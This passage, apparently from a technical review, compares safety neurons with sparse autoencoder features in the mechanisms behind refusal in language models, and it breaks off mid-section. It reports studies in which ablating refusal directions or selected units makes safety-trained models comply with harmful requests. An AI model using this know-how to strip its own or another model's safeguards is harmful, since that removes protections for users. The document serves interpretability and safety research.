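# Do safety neurons and sparse autoencoder features identify the same mechanisms?

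## Background on neurons, learned features and refusal

Developers train chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, has produced two kinds of explanation for these refusals. Suppose two teams study the same language model. One team searches the model's components and lists a few hundred neurons that make the model refuse less often when switched off. The other trains a second network on the model's internal activity and lists a few dozen learned features that have the same effect when switched off. The two lists cannot share an entry, because neurons and features are different kinds of unit, but they may describe either the same mechanism or two different ones.

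### The residual stream and the gated MLP

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write, in essence, as

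x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

where the attention term also draws on earlier positions. The running sum is the residual stream. Since layers only ever add to it, the vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of every attention part and every MLP up to that depth. Researchers speak of components "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it.

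Most recent open models use a gated MLP, a design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced in several versions:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream vector after a rescaling step, σ is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_gate and W_up each map x into a larger hidden space, and W_down maps the product back. Llama models use SwiGLU and Gemma models use GeGLU, which differ only in σ. Shazeer found that gated layers predicted held-out text a little better than ungated layers with the same number of parameters, but did not explain why.

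A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector, after the multiplication and before W_down. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, defines it the same way. Neuron i has the activation

a_i = σ(w_gate,i · x)(w_up,i · x)

and the whole layer's output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i w_down,i

Neuron i's write vector, w_down,i, is column i of W_down. It is fixed after training, so only the neuron's activation changes from one input to the next. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream is its activation times this vector, so it always lies along the same line.

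The reading side is less tidy. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate,i and w_up,i, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that in many neurons the two are close to orthogonal. They also point out that a strong activation can have either sign, so the same neuron adds its write vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. This is awkward for anyone who wants to compare a neuron with a feature that has one reading vector and never goes negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, deal with it by splitting each neuron in two. Write g for w_gate,i · x and u for w_up,i · x. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product gu, and

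gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

The activation is thus most positive for inputs along w_up,i + w_gate,i and most negative for inputs along w_up,i − w_gate,i, up to sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. The first is paired with the write vector +w_down,i and the second with −w_down,i. The approximation holds for strong activations but is less accurate for weak ones.

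Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use a thought experiment to explain why one might study neurons rather than arbitrary directions in the network. Suppose one multiplies a set of activations by an invertible matrix and builds the inverse into the next weights. The model behaves exactly as before, but its coordinates are completely different. This works for the residual stream, so its individual coordinates have no special standing, but it fails for the hidden layer of an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, observe that earlier comparisons with learned features often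 treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W_down, as the neurons. Such comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because the MLP's output has no privileged basis.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons do not correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and an observer can infer little from its activation about which of those things the input contains. If a neuron on the first team's list also fires on Korean text, the label "refusal neuron" describes only part of what it does.

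The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A network can give each concept one of these directions, with a little interference when two concepts occur together. The interference does less harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network storing five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks with synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues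 said they did not know how far the result generalises.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens on the remaining inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

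The neuron seemed to be a poor unit of explanation, so researchers looked for a better one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) identify the same problem as Bricken and colleagues and propose the same solution, sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues have since challenged the premise that neurons are poor units of explanation.

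### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a few active units out of a very large stock. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of such networks for Google's Gemma 3 models, give the standard form. An encoder computes the feature activations, and a decoder turns them back into a vector:

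f(x) = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function φ sets negative or small values to zero. A feature is one entry of f. Its decoder vector d_j is column j of W_dec, and the collection of these columns is the dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the features' activity, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token. What the dictionary fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error:

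ε = x − x̂, so that x = b_dec + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j + ε

The reconstruction error ε is seldom small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in ε. Any part of the refusal mechanism that lies in ε will be missing from the second team's list, however carefully that team searches.

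A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output. Its error is therefore MLP(x) − ŷ, where ŷ is the decoder's output. Dunefsky and colleagues describe it as a wide, sparsely active imitation of the original layer. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the model Pythia-410M, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, roughly a tie. The advantage they claim is that each transcoder feature has an encoder on the layer's input side and a decoder on its output side, whereas an SAE on the MLP's output shows which features come out but not how the layer computed them. Leaving attention aside, one transcoder feature's contribution to another in a later layer is its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder with the later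 feature's encoder. McDougall and colleagues also trained a variant, the skip transcoder, which adds a learned linear map from input to output that bypasses the features.

The point in the model where researchers attach a dictionary determines what its features can represent.

| Unit | What it takes as input | Whose output it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Residual stream entering one MLP | That MLP |
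| Transcoder feature | Residual stream entering one MLP | That MLP |
| SAE feature on MLP activations or MLP output | Hidden vector or output of one MLP | That MLP |
| SAE feature on attention output | Output of one layer's attention | That layer's attention |
| SAE feature on the residual stream | Residual stream after some layer | The embedding and all attention and MLPs up to that layer |

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream at the middle of the model, partly because it is smaller than the MLP's hidden layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Much of the work on refusal has made the same choice, which complicates any comparison with neurons. A neuron in layer 12 supplies one term of the sum that an SAE at layer 20 decomposes. A single feature of that SAE may combine contributions from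 hundreds of neurons across many layers, as well as from attention heads, which no list of neurons can include. Comparing a neuron with a transcoder feature is much fairer, because both take the same input and contribute to the same output.

### Ablation and activation patching

A unit can be active whenever a model refuses without helping to cause the refusal. Researchers test whether it contributes by intervening on it. In an ablation, they fix the unit's activation at zero, or at its average over some set of texts, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Arora and colleagues prefer the average for their main results because setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use.

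Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the same unit's value from another run or another model. A typical experiment uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". If copying one neuron's value from the second run into the first shifts the prediction from "are" towards "is", that neuron carries information about grammatical number. For refusal, the pair would be a harmful request and a harmless one of similar form.

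Both methods show only what happens on the inputs tested. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this limit with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one sentence may show that this feature drives a later feature, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without effect.

Ablating a neuron and ablating a feature are also different operations. Ablating a neuron deletes a term from a sum the model computes. A feature exists only in the auxiliary network, and the experimenter has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error ε. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) set the chosen features to zero, decode the rest, and replace the original activation with the result. This also discards ε, which may account for some of the effect.

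### The refusal direction

Some of the best-known work on refusal studies a direction in the residual stream rather than neurons or learned features. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average residual stream activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, and selected a single difference vector. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers removed the component along this vector from the residual stream. When they added the vector, models also refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers concluded that the direction is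 necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later work also finds that directions control refusal, but it finds more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found several independent directions, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed that two orthogonal directions need not be independent, because an intervention on one can alter the other as the signal passes through later, nonlinear layers. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in the survey of the field in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. The harmfulness direction can persist in the activations when the refusal direction has been suppressed, so a unit tied to harmfulness and a unit tied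 to refusal may belong to different stages of the process.

Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 still increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing a direction had a more selective effect, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and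 refusals for safety share a dominant direction, but that what one learns from safety refusals carries over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse.

The refusal direction provides a common measure for comparing neurons and sparse autoencoder features. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, an MLP's output along it is Σ_i a_i (w_down,i · r), where each term is one neuron's direct contribution. A feature's contribution is likewise f_j (d_j · r). This comparison is limited because two sets of units could write along different directions inside one cone of refusal directions, appear unrelated by this measure, and both produce refusals.

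### Three senses of correspondence

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied MLP layers in general, not refusal in particular, and noticed that many transcoder features seemed to be copies of single neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature when its weights, activation pattern and role in the circuit (the small set of connected units that accounts for a behaviour) all correspond to those of one neuron. For refusal, it is useful to examine these three properties separately.

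Two units have matching weights if they read and write along nearly the same directions, which can be checked without any text. For a transcoder feature, the check uses cosine similarity to compare its encoder with the neuron's effective encoder, and its decoder with the neuron's write vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski require both similarities to exceed a threshold of about 0.6 or 0.7. This is a demanding standard because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal.

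Two units have matching activations if they are active on the same tokens, and checking this requires running the model on a body of text. Units with matching activations can still write different vectors. If the text is mostly ordinary web pages and contains few harmful requests, agreement on it is weak evidence of agreement on harmful requests.

Two units, or two sets of units, have the same causal role if intervening on either changes the model's behaviour in the same way and through the same later steps. Ten neurons that each supply a tenth of a feature's effect could together match its causal role, even if no single neuron's weights resemble the feature's.

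## How safety neurons are found and how stable they are

Researchers must decide which neurons count as safety neurons before comparing them with sparse autoencoder features, and they have done so in several ways. "Safety neuron" can mean a neuron whose activation changes during safety training, one whose removal disturbs the processing of harmful requests, or one that responds differently to harmful and harmless requests. A neuron can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a neuron that responds to the names of chemicals may be more active on harmful requests without affecting refusal.

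### Change in activation during safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that safety training changes most. They trained each of three pretrained models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) in two stages. The first stage used ordinary conversations to teach the model to follow instructions. The second used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, to teach it to prefer harmless responses. Comparing each model before and after the second stage isolates the effect of safety training.

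The comparison makes sense only if a neuron has the same function in both models, but ordinary fine-tuning would change its read and write vectors. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training with (IA)³, which freezes the original weights and learns a scaling factor for each neuron's activation. Safety training could therefore make a neuron's contribution larger or smaller, but could not change its read vector or the line along which it writes.

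To score the neurons, the researchers had the instruction-trained model answer 200 prompts and then ran both models on the resulting text. A neuron's change score is the root mean square difference between its two activations:

S_i = √( (1/T) Σ_t (a_i,t − a′_i,t)² )

Here t indexes the T response tokens (about 40,000), a_i,t is neuron i's activation in the instruction-trained model, and a′_i,t is its activation in the safety-trained model. Both models process the same text, so differences in activation do not come from differences in wording. The score does not distinguish neurons that safety training strengthens from those it weakens. It also measures absolute change, so a neuron with large activations can score highly after a small proportional change.

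Chen and colleagues then tested the causal effect of the top-ranked neurons with a method they call dynamic activation patching. They run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons. They then run the less safe model on the same text, overwrite only those neurons with the stored values, and add the patched model's next token to the text. They repeat both runs until the response is complete, because activation patching usually covers a single predicted token, which is too little text to judge safety.

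A separately trained model rated each response, with lower ratings for safer responses. The ratings fell as the researchers patched more neurons in order of change score. At about 20,000 neurons (5.7 per cent of those in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma), the patched models reached over 90 per cent of the safety-trained models' ratings on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions. In Llama 2, the average rating fell from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained model's −11.8. Patching random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. Patching 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking had much less effect than patching the top 20,000. The final version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, also reports that patching about 5 per cent of neurons restores over 90 per cent of safety performance.

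The 90 per cent figure compares the models' scores, not their improvement. In Gemma, safety training lowered the cost score from −8.2 to −13.6, and patching lowered it to −12.6. The patched model had 93 per cent of the safety-trained model's score but only 81 per cent of its improvement. On another benchmark, HarmBench, patching produced 71 to 82 per cent of the improvement, depending on the model. These effects are large for so few neurons, but they don't account for the full effect of safety training.

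Chen and colleagues applied (IA)³ only to the MLP layers, so safety training could directly alter neurons but not attention. The experiment therefore cannot show that neurons matter more than attention heads, although it does show that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the change. Chen and colleagues point out that developers often train all of a model's weights, and that the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown.

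Chen and colleagues then checked which tokens the highest-ranked neurons directly promote by multiplying each neuron's write vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. For the top neurons in Llama 2, none of these tokens were related to safety. One neuron promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. The neurons may affect safety through later layers rather than by directly promoting words such as "sorry", but the researchers did not trace how. Anyone who matched neurons to features by their labels would be unlikely to pair a closing-bracket neuron with a refusal feature, even if the two had the same causal role.

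Many of these neurons matter for helpfulness too. When Chen and colleagues trained models to be helpful instead of harmless and ranked the neurons again, about 15,000 appeared in both lists. Copying those neurons' activations from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one made its responses more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The ranking for reasoning data was much less similar, so the overlap does not arise simply because the same highly active neurons top every list. In this experiment, the neurons' activation values distinguish safe behaviour more than their identity does.

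### Removal, contrast and learned masks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, need only one model, which has already had safety training. For each unit i and request x, they measure how far a layer's output h(x) moves when the unit is missing:

D_i(x) = ‖h_without i(x) − h(x)‖

They call a unit a safety neuron if D_i(x) reaches a set threshold on every request in a collection of harmful ones. For an MLP neuron, which supplies one term of the layer's output, the formula reduces to

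D_i(x) = |a_i(x)| · ‖w_down,i‖

This expression does not refer to refusal or compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so a neuron that contributes heavily to every English sentence would meet the criterion.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the selected units matter for safety by ablating them. In Llama 2 7B Chat, ablating these units, about 0.5 per cent of the total, raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 87 per cent. Average accuracy on two tests of general ability fell slightly, from 36.5 to 34.8 per cent. Ablating the same number of random units raised compliance only to 6 per cent. Refusal evidently depends on some of the selected units, though not necessarily all of them.

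Many of these units are not neurons in Chen and colleagues' sense. Zhao and colleagues count any row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention layers, and in Llama 2 7B Chat 77 per cent of the selected units are in attention matrices. Zhao and colleagues also find that safety depends mainly on units in the early layers, while the neurons that Chen and colleagues selected in Llama 2 are mostly in the deep layers. Both findings could be right, since early attention units might help the model recognise a harmful request and later neurons might be where safety training adjusts the response.

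A third approach compares neuron activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on the two kinds of prompt and keeps the top 0.1 per cent. Ablating these neurons reduced refusals by more than half in six of eight instruction-trained models from the Llama and Qwen families, while the responses stayed coherent. The selected neurons were concentrated in the last layers. But the same method also selected neurons mainly from the last layers when it was applied to capital cities and to subject–verb agreement, so their depth is not evidence that those layers are specific to refusal.

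Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, a method for safety training, also contrast harmful and harmless prompts, but they consider the neurons of a layer together. They train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the layer's activations, and then standardise the weight w_i that the probe gives to each unit:

z_i = (w_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights in that layer. They keep units with positive weights and a z_i above a threshold such as 3. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe can divide the weight between them or give it all to one, so a neuron can miss the threshold even though its activation separates the prompts well. Strictly speaking, the units are half-neurons, because Behrouzi and colleagues record the outputs of W_gate and W_up separately, before the model multiplies them.

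Both contrasts depend on the choice of harmless prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues took theirs from a collection of reasoning questions, which differ from harmful requests in subject and style as well as harmfulness, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell the two apart.

Other researchers search for a whole set of units at once. They attach a switch to every unit, together called a mask, and adjust all the switches by gradient descent until a small set meets some goal. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used a mask to select 0.79 per cent of neurons and 3.03 per cent of attention heads, with "neuron" again defined broadly. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, trained masks on models that had only been pretrained. Their two main aims were that the model should refuse when only the selected units in the MLPs are on (faithfulness, in the terms of circuit research)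 and comply when only those units are off (completeness).

The resulting sets contained under 1 per cent of units, and with only these switched on, the models refused every harmful test prompt. This result is weaker than it sounds because the mask training and the test both used only harmful prompts, so a set of units that produced a refusal to any prompt would have done equally well. Also, a third of the matrices that Yu, Huang and colleagues searched were W_down matrices, which they divided by rows. Each row computes one coordinate of the residual stream, and these coordinates have no privileged status.

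### Why the reported sizes differ

| Source | Reason for selecting a unit | Kind of unit | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Large change in activation during safety training | MLP neuron | 2.9 to 5.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Large effect of removal on every harmful request | Row or column of any weight matrix | Under 1% |
| Yu, Fu and colleagues | Kept by a trained mask | Attention head, or output coordinate of a weight matrix | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons |
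| Yu, Huang and colleagues | Kept by a trained mask | Row of an MLP weight matrix | 0.74 to 0.80% |
| Herring and colleagues | Large difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts | MLP neuron | 0.1% |

Llama 2 7B has 352,256 MLP neurons, so 5.7 per cent is about 20,000 neurons and 0.1 per cent is about 350. The percentages vary partly because the studies count different units. Zhao and colleagues present their smaller percentage as an advance on the 5 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported, but the two are shares of different totals.

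The cutoffs also differ. Chen and colleagues added neurons until the patched model was nearly as safe as the safety-trained one. Herring and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.1 per cent in advance because it reliably changed behaviour. Zhao and colleagues describe a threshold on the effect of removing a unit, but Yu, Huang and colleagues report that the released code keeps a preset number of the highest-scoring units for each prompt, then takes those common to all prompts. None of these cutoffs corresponds to a clear gap between safety neurons and the rest. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, and scores then fell continuously to about 0.035 for the 20,000th neuron.

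More fundamentally, the experiments measure different things. Chen et al. counted the neurons they had to adjust to make an unsafe model safe, whereas Zhao et al. and Herring et al. counted the units whose removal makes a safe model unsafe. Suppose that a refusal requires ten neurons to be active together. Switching off one of them is enough to prevent the refusal, but producing it in a model that lacks it would require setting all ten. A set of units large enough to break a mechanism can therefore be much smaller than the whole mechanism.

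This may also explain why the effects build up differently. Chen and colleagues found that safety improved gradually as they patched more neurons. Zhao and colleagues saw little effect from ablating a few units, then a sudden rise in harmful responses when they ablated 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of units, depending on the model. The percentage of safety neurons reported for a model therefore also depends on the selection rule, cutoff and test.

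### Whether repeated searches agree

If a selection rule picks out a real mechanism, repeating the search under slightly different conditions should find mostly the same units. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds, and the resulting lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95 per cent. All five runs started from the same pretrained weights, used the same data, and could only rescale neurons. Randomness in training therefore has little effect on the list, but these runs did not test how much the choice of data matters.

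Behrouzi and colleagues tested how much the set of units they identified changed with the data and with the probe's random seed. They compared sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1. Replacing one collection of harmful prompts with another, while keeping the harmless prompts the same, gave an average similarity of 0.90 across ten models. Changing only the seed gave a lower average, 0.77, with individual models ranging from 0.63 to 0.91.

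It is odd that the seed matters more than the prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation to redundant neurons and to neurons close to the threshold. This is plausible, since a probe with thousands of inputs can separate the prompts in many nearly equivalent ways, and the seed influences which one it learns. The seed's effect also suggests some caution about the 0.90 agreement. The two searches used the same harmless prompts and may have used the same seed, each of which would have raised the agreement.

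Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set a harder test. They argue that a safety region, meaning the part of a model's weights responsible for safety, should be the same whichever harmful dataset one uses to find it. They call this property convergent identifiability. They applied several selection methods, including that of Zhao and colleagues, to ten datasets each, and divided the number of units selected with all ten by the number selected with any of them:

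IoU = |R₁ ∩ … ∩ R₁₀| / |R₁ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀|

For Zhao and colleagues' method, this intersection over union ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 in four models. Li and colleagues call such values low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region.

These figures look much worse than the 0.90 that Behrouzi and colleagues report, but much of the gap comes from comparing ten sets instead of two. Suppose that every dataset yields the same core of c units plus u extra units that no other dataset yields. Then

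similarity of two sets = c / (c + 2u)

IoU of ten sets = c / (c + 10u)

If u is 7.5 per cent of c, any two sets have a similarity of 0.87, but the IoU across all ten is only 0.57. The extra units in real searches will not follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows that the sets from any two datasets can agree strongly even when the IoU across all ten is about 0.5.

Li and colleagues found a more serious problem when they removed the units that the same method selects for harmless instructions. The IoU of the remaining units was only 0.14 to 0.19. In the same simplified example, an IoU of 0.17 corresponds to a similarity of 0.50 between two sets. Much of the stable core therefore consisted of units that the model uses for instructions in general, as one would expect from a rule that selects units with large effects without checking them against harmless prompts. The subtraction may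 exaggerate the instability somewhat, because it leaves many units that barely pass the threshold on harmful prompts and barely miss it on harmless ones. Small changes in the data would move these units in or out of the set.

The neurons identified also depend on the source of the prompts. Nine of the ten datasets were samples from one large collection, and the tenth was the one Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama 3 8B, after the subtraction, adding the last of the nine samples to the comparison lowered the IoU by 3 per cent, whereas adding the tenth dataset last lowered it by 24 per cent. Agreement between samples from one collection is therefore a poor guide to agreement between collections. Changing the language has an even larger effect. Zhao and colleagues searched separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that the sets for two languages typically overlapped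 by less than 30 per cent.

Masks show the lowest agreement under unchanged conditions. When Yu, Huang and colleagues trained several masks independently on the same checkpoint of a model, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.26, equivalent to two sets of equal size sharing about 41 per cent of their units. They infer that the model has several redundant circuits that can each produce refusal. The low overlap could instead reflect the method, since the search may stop before it has converged on the units that matter. In their ablation experiments, at least, they trained each mask on 100 prompts for only 50 updates.

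The figures may differ partly because some searches have more freedom in which neurons they select. Chen and colleagues rank each neuron separately by a fixed formula, so a neuron's rank does not depend on whether a similar one is already on the list. A probe can shift weight between neurons that carry the same information, and a mask can drop a unit that another makes unnecessary. If the model contains many interchangeable units, rankings will tend to include most of them every time, while masks will tend to include a different selection each time. In that case, masks could agree poorly even if the mechanism is stable, but a single mask would show only part of it.

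These figures limit how much agreement we can expect between safety neurons and features. If two runs of the same neuron search share only 41 per cent of their neurons, a feature set that matches 41 per cent of the neurons from one run agrees with that run as well as a second run would.

### The same neurons before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already contain safety neurons and that safety training makes use of them. The first part is true by design in their experiment, because (IA)³ doesn't change the pretrained reading and write vectors. The more informative result is that rescaling lowered Llama 2's average cost on BeaverTails from 2.2 to −11.8, compared with −14.0 for Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version. By this measure, a pretrained model has most of the neurons it needs to respond safely, but it uses them at the wrong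 strengths.

Herring and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-trained versions of the same models and reached a different conclusion. In both versions, the neurons that best separate harmful from harmless prompts are mostly in the late layers, but few of them are the same neurons. The two versions of Llama 3.2 1B shared 17 of their top 200 neurons (8.5 per cent), and those of Qwen2.5 3B shared 28 (14 per cent). Ablating the neurons selected in the pretrained models changed the content of the responses but had little consistent effect on refusal. Herring and colleagues conclude that instruction training turns an existing ability to tell harmful from harmless prompts into a mechanism that controls refusal.

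The low overlap is hard to interpret, however. The two versions also shared only 12 to 29 per cent of neurons for capital cities and subject–verb agreement, which there is no reason to expect safety training to change. Herring and colleagues appear to have selected these neurons with just eight prompts of each kind, so another eight might have produced a different top 200 in the same model. Without comparing selections from different prompts in the same model, one cannot tell how much of the turnover is due to training. The lack of effect on refusal in pretrained models is not decisive either, because most of these models already refused fewer than 15 per cent of harmful prompts.

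Yu, Huang and colleagues report that pretrained models do contain units that control refusal. Their results conflict most clearly with Herring and colleagues' on the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B. Herring and colleagues' ablation reduced its refusals only from 20 to 16 per cent, whereas Yu, Huang and colleagues' ablation reduced them from 61 per cent to under 1 per cent. The different starting points suggest that the prompts or their format made the model behave more like an assistant in Yu, Huang and colleagues' study. The teams also selected units differently, as Yu, Huang and colleagues trained their mask specifically to separate refusal from compliance.

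The random control weakens the conclusion for Qwen. Ablating an equal number of random units lowered its refusals from 61 to 23 per cent, so more than half of the reduction did not require the selected units. The contrast was clearer in Llama 3 8B, where refusals fell from 55 per cent to zero when the selected units were ablated and to 38 per cent when random ones were. The third model in the ablation experiment, a version of Mistral 7B, had already received instruction training, so it provides no evidence about pretrained models.

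Yu, Huang and colleagues tracked a refusal circuit in Llama 3 8B through 20 checkpoints of safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The similarity between neighbouring circuits fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the similarity between the original circuit and later ones was about 0.60. They interpret this as a gradual change in the mechanism. But independent searches on a single checkpoint agree poorly, so continuing the search might change the circuit even if the model stayed the same.

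In a final experiment, Yu, Huang and colleagues tested whether the units found in a pretrained model are a good place to add safety. When they restricted safety training in Llama 3 8B to the selected units, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 50 to about 5 per cent. When they trained the same number of random units instead, it fell to about 20 per cent. The selected units worked clearly better, but training random units, which no search had linked to refusal, still produced much of the improvement.

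## How sparse autoencoders find safety features

A search for safety neurons ranks units already in the model, but a search for safety features can find only what a trained dictionary contains. The number of safety features found therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, changing only how many features could be active at once. The dictionary contained 366 features related to harmful topics when 20 features could be active, 1,160 at 200, 264 at 1,000, and none at 2,000. Even with identical settings, a different random seed gives a somewhat different dictionary.

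Most features in any dictionary are unrelated to safety, so researchers also need a rule for selecting the relevant ones. Some rules are based only on what activates a feature, while others are based on how the feature affects the response.

### Features that represent harmful topics

Weng and colleagues looked for features that represent pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They built pairs of queries by having a language model rewrite each query to leave out one concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. Suppose that there are n pairs, and that a feature is active on A of the original queries and B of the rewritten ones. Its scores are

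precision = A / (A + B)

recall = A / n

Weng and colleagues kept the features that exceeded a threshold on both scores. They had a second language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested the explanation by using it to predict where in a text the feature would be active. The resulting catalogue contains 1,758 explained features in the four domains.

This rule does not depend on the model's response. A feature that responds to the names of pornographic websites qualifies whether the model refuses to discuss them, describes them neutrally or recommends them. In one example, features for sexual exploitation were active on an English request that the model refused, and weaker or inactive on a Hindi version that it answered. The features may contribute to refusal, or the model may have understood the Hindi less well, which would affect many other features too. Weng and colleagues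 describe their evidence as mainly correlational, with preliminary steering experiments on a few features.

The catalogue is thus a poor estimate of how many features drive refusal. It would also be a poor comparison for the neurons that Chen and colleagues found, since they tested those neurons by their effect on responses. The two sets could differ completely and still be consistent with the same account of how the model refuses.

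### Difference in firing rate

Joad and colleagues used a rule that does take the response into account. Let R be a set of harmful prompts that the model refuses and A a set of harmless prompts that it answers. The score of feature j is the difference between the shares of the two sets on which it is active:

Δ_j = (1/|R|) Σ_{x∈R} 1[f_j(x) > 0] − (1/|A|) Σ_{x∈A} 1[f_j(x) > 0]

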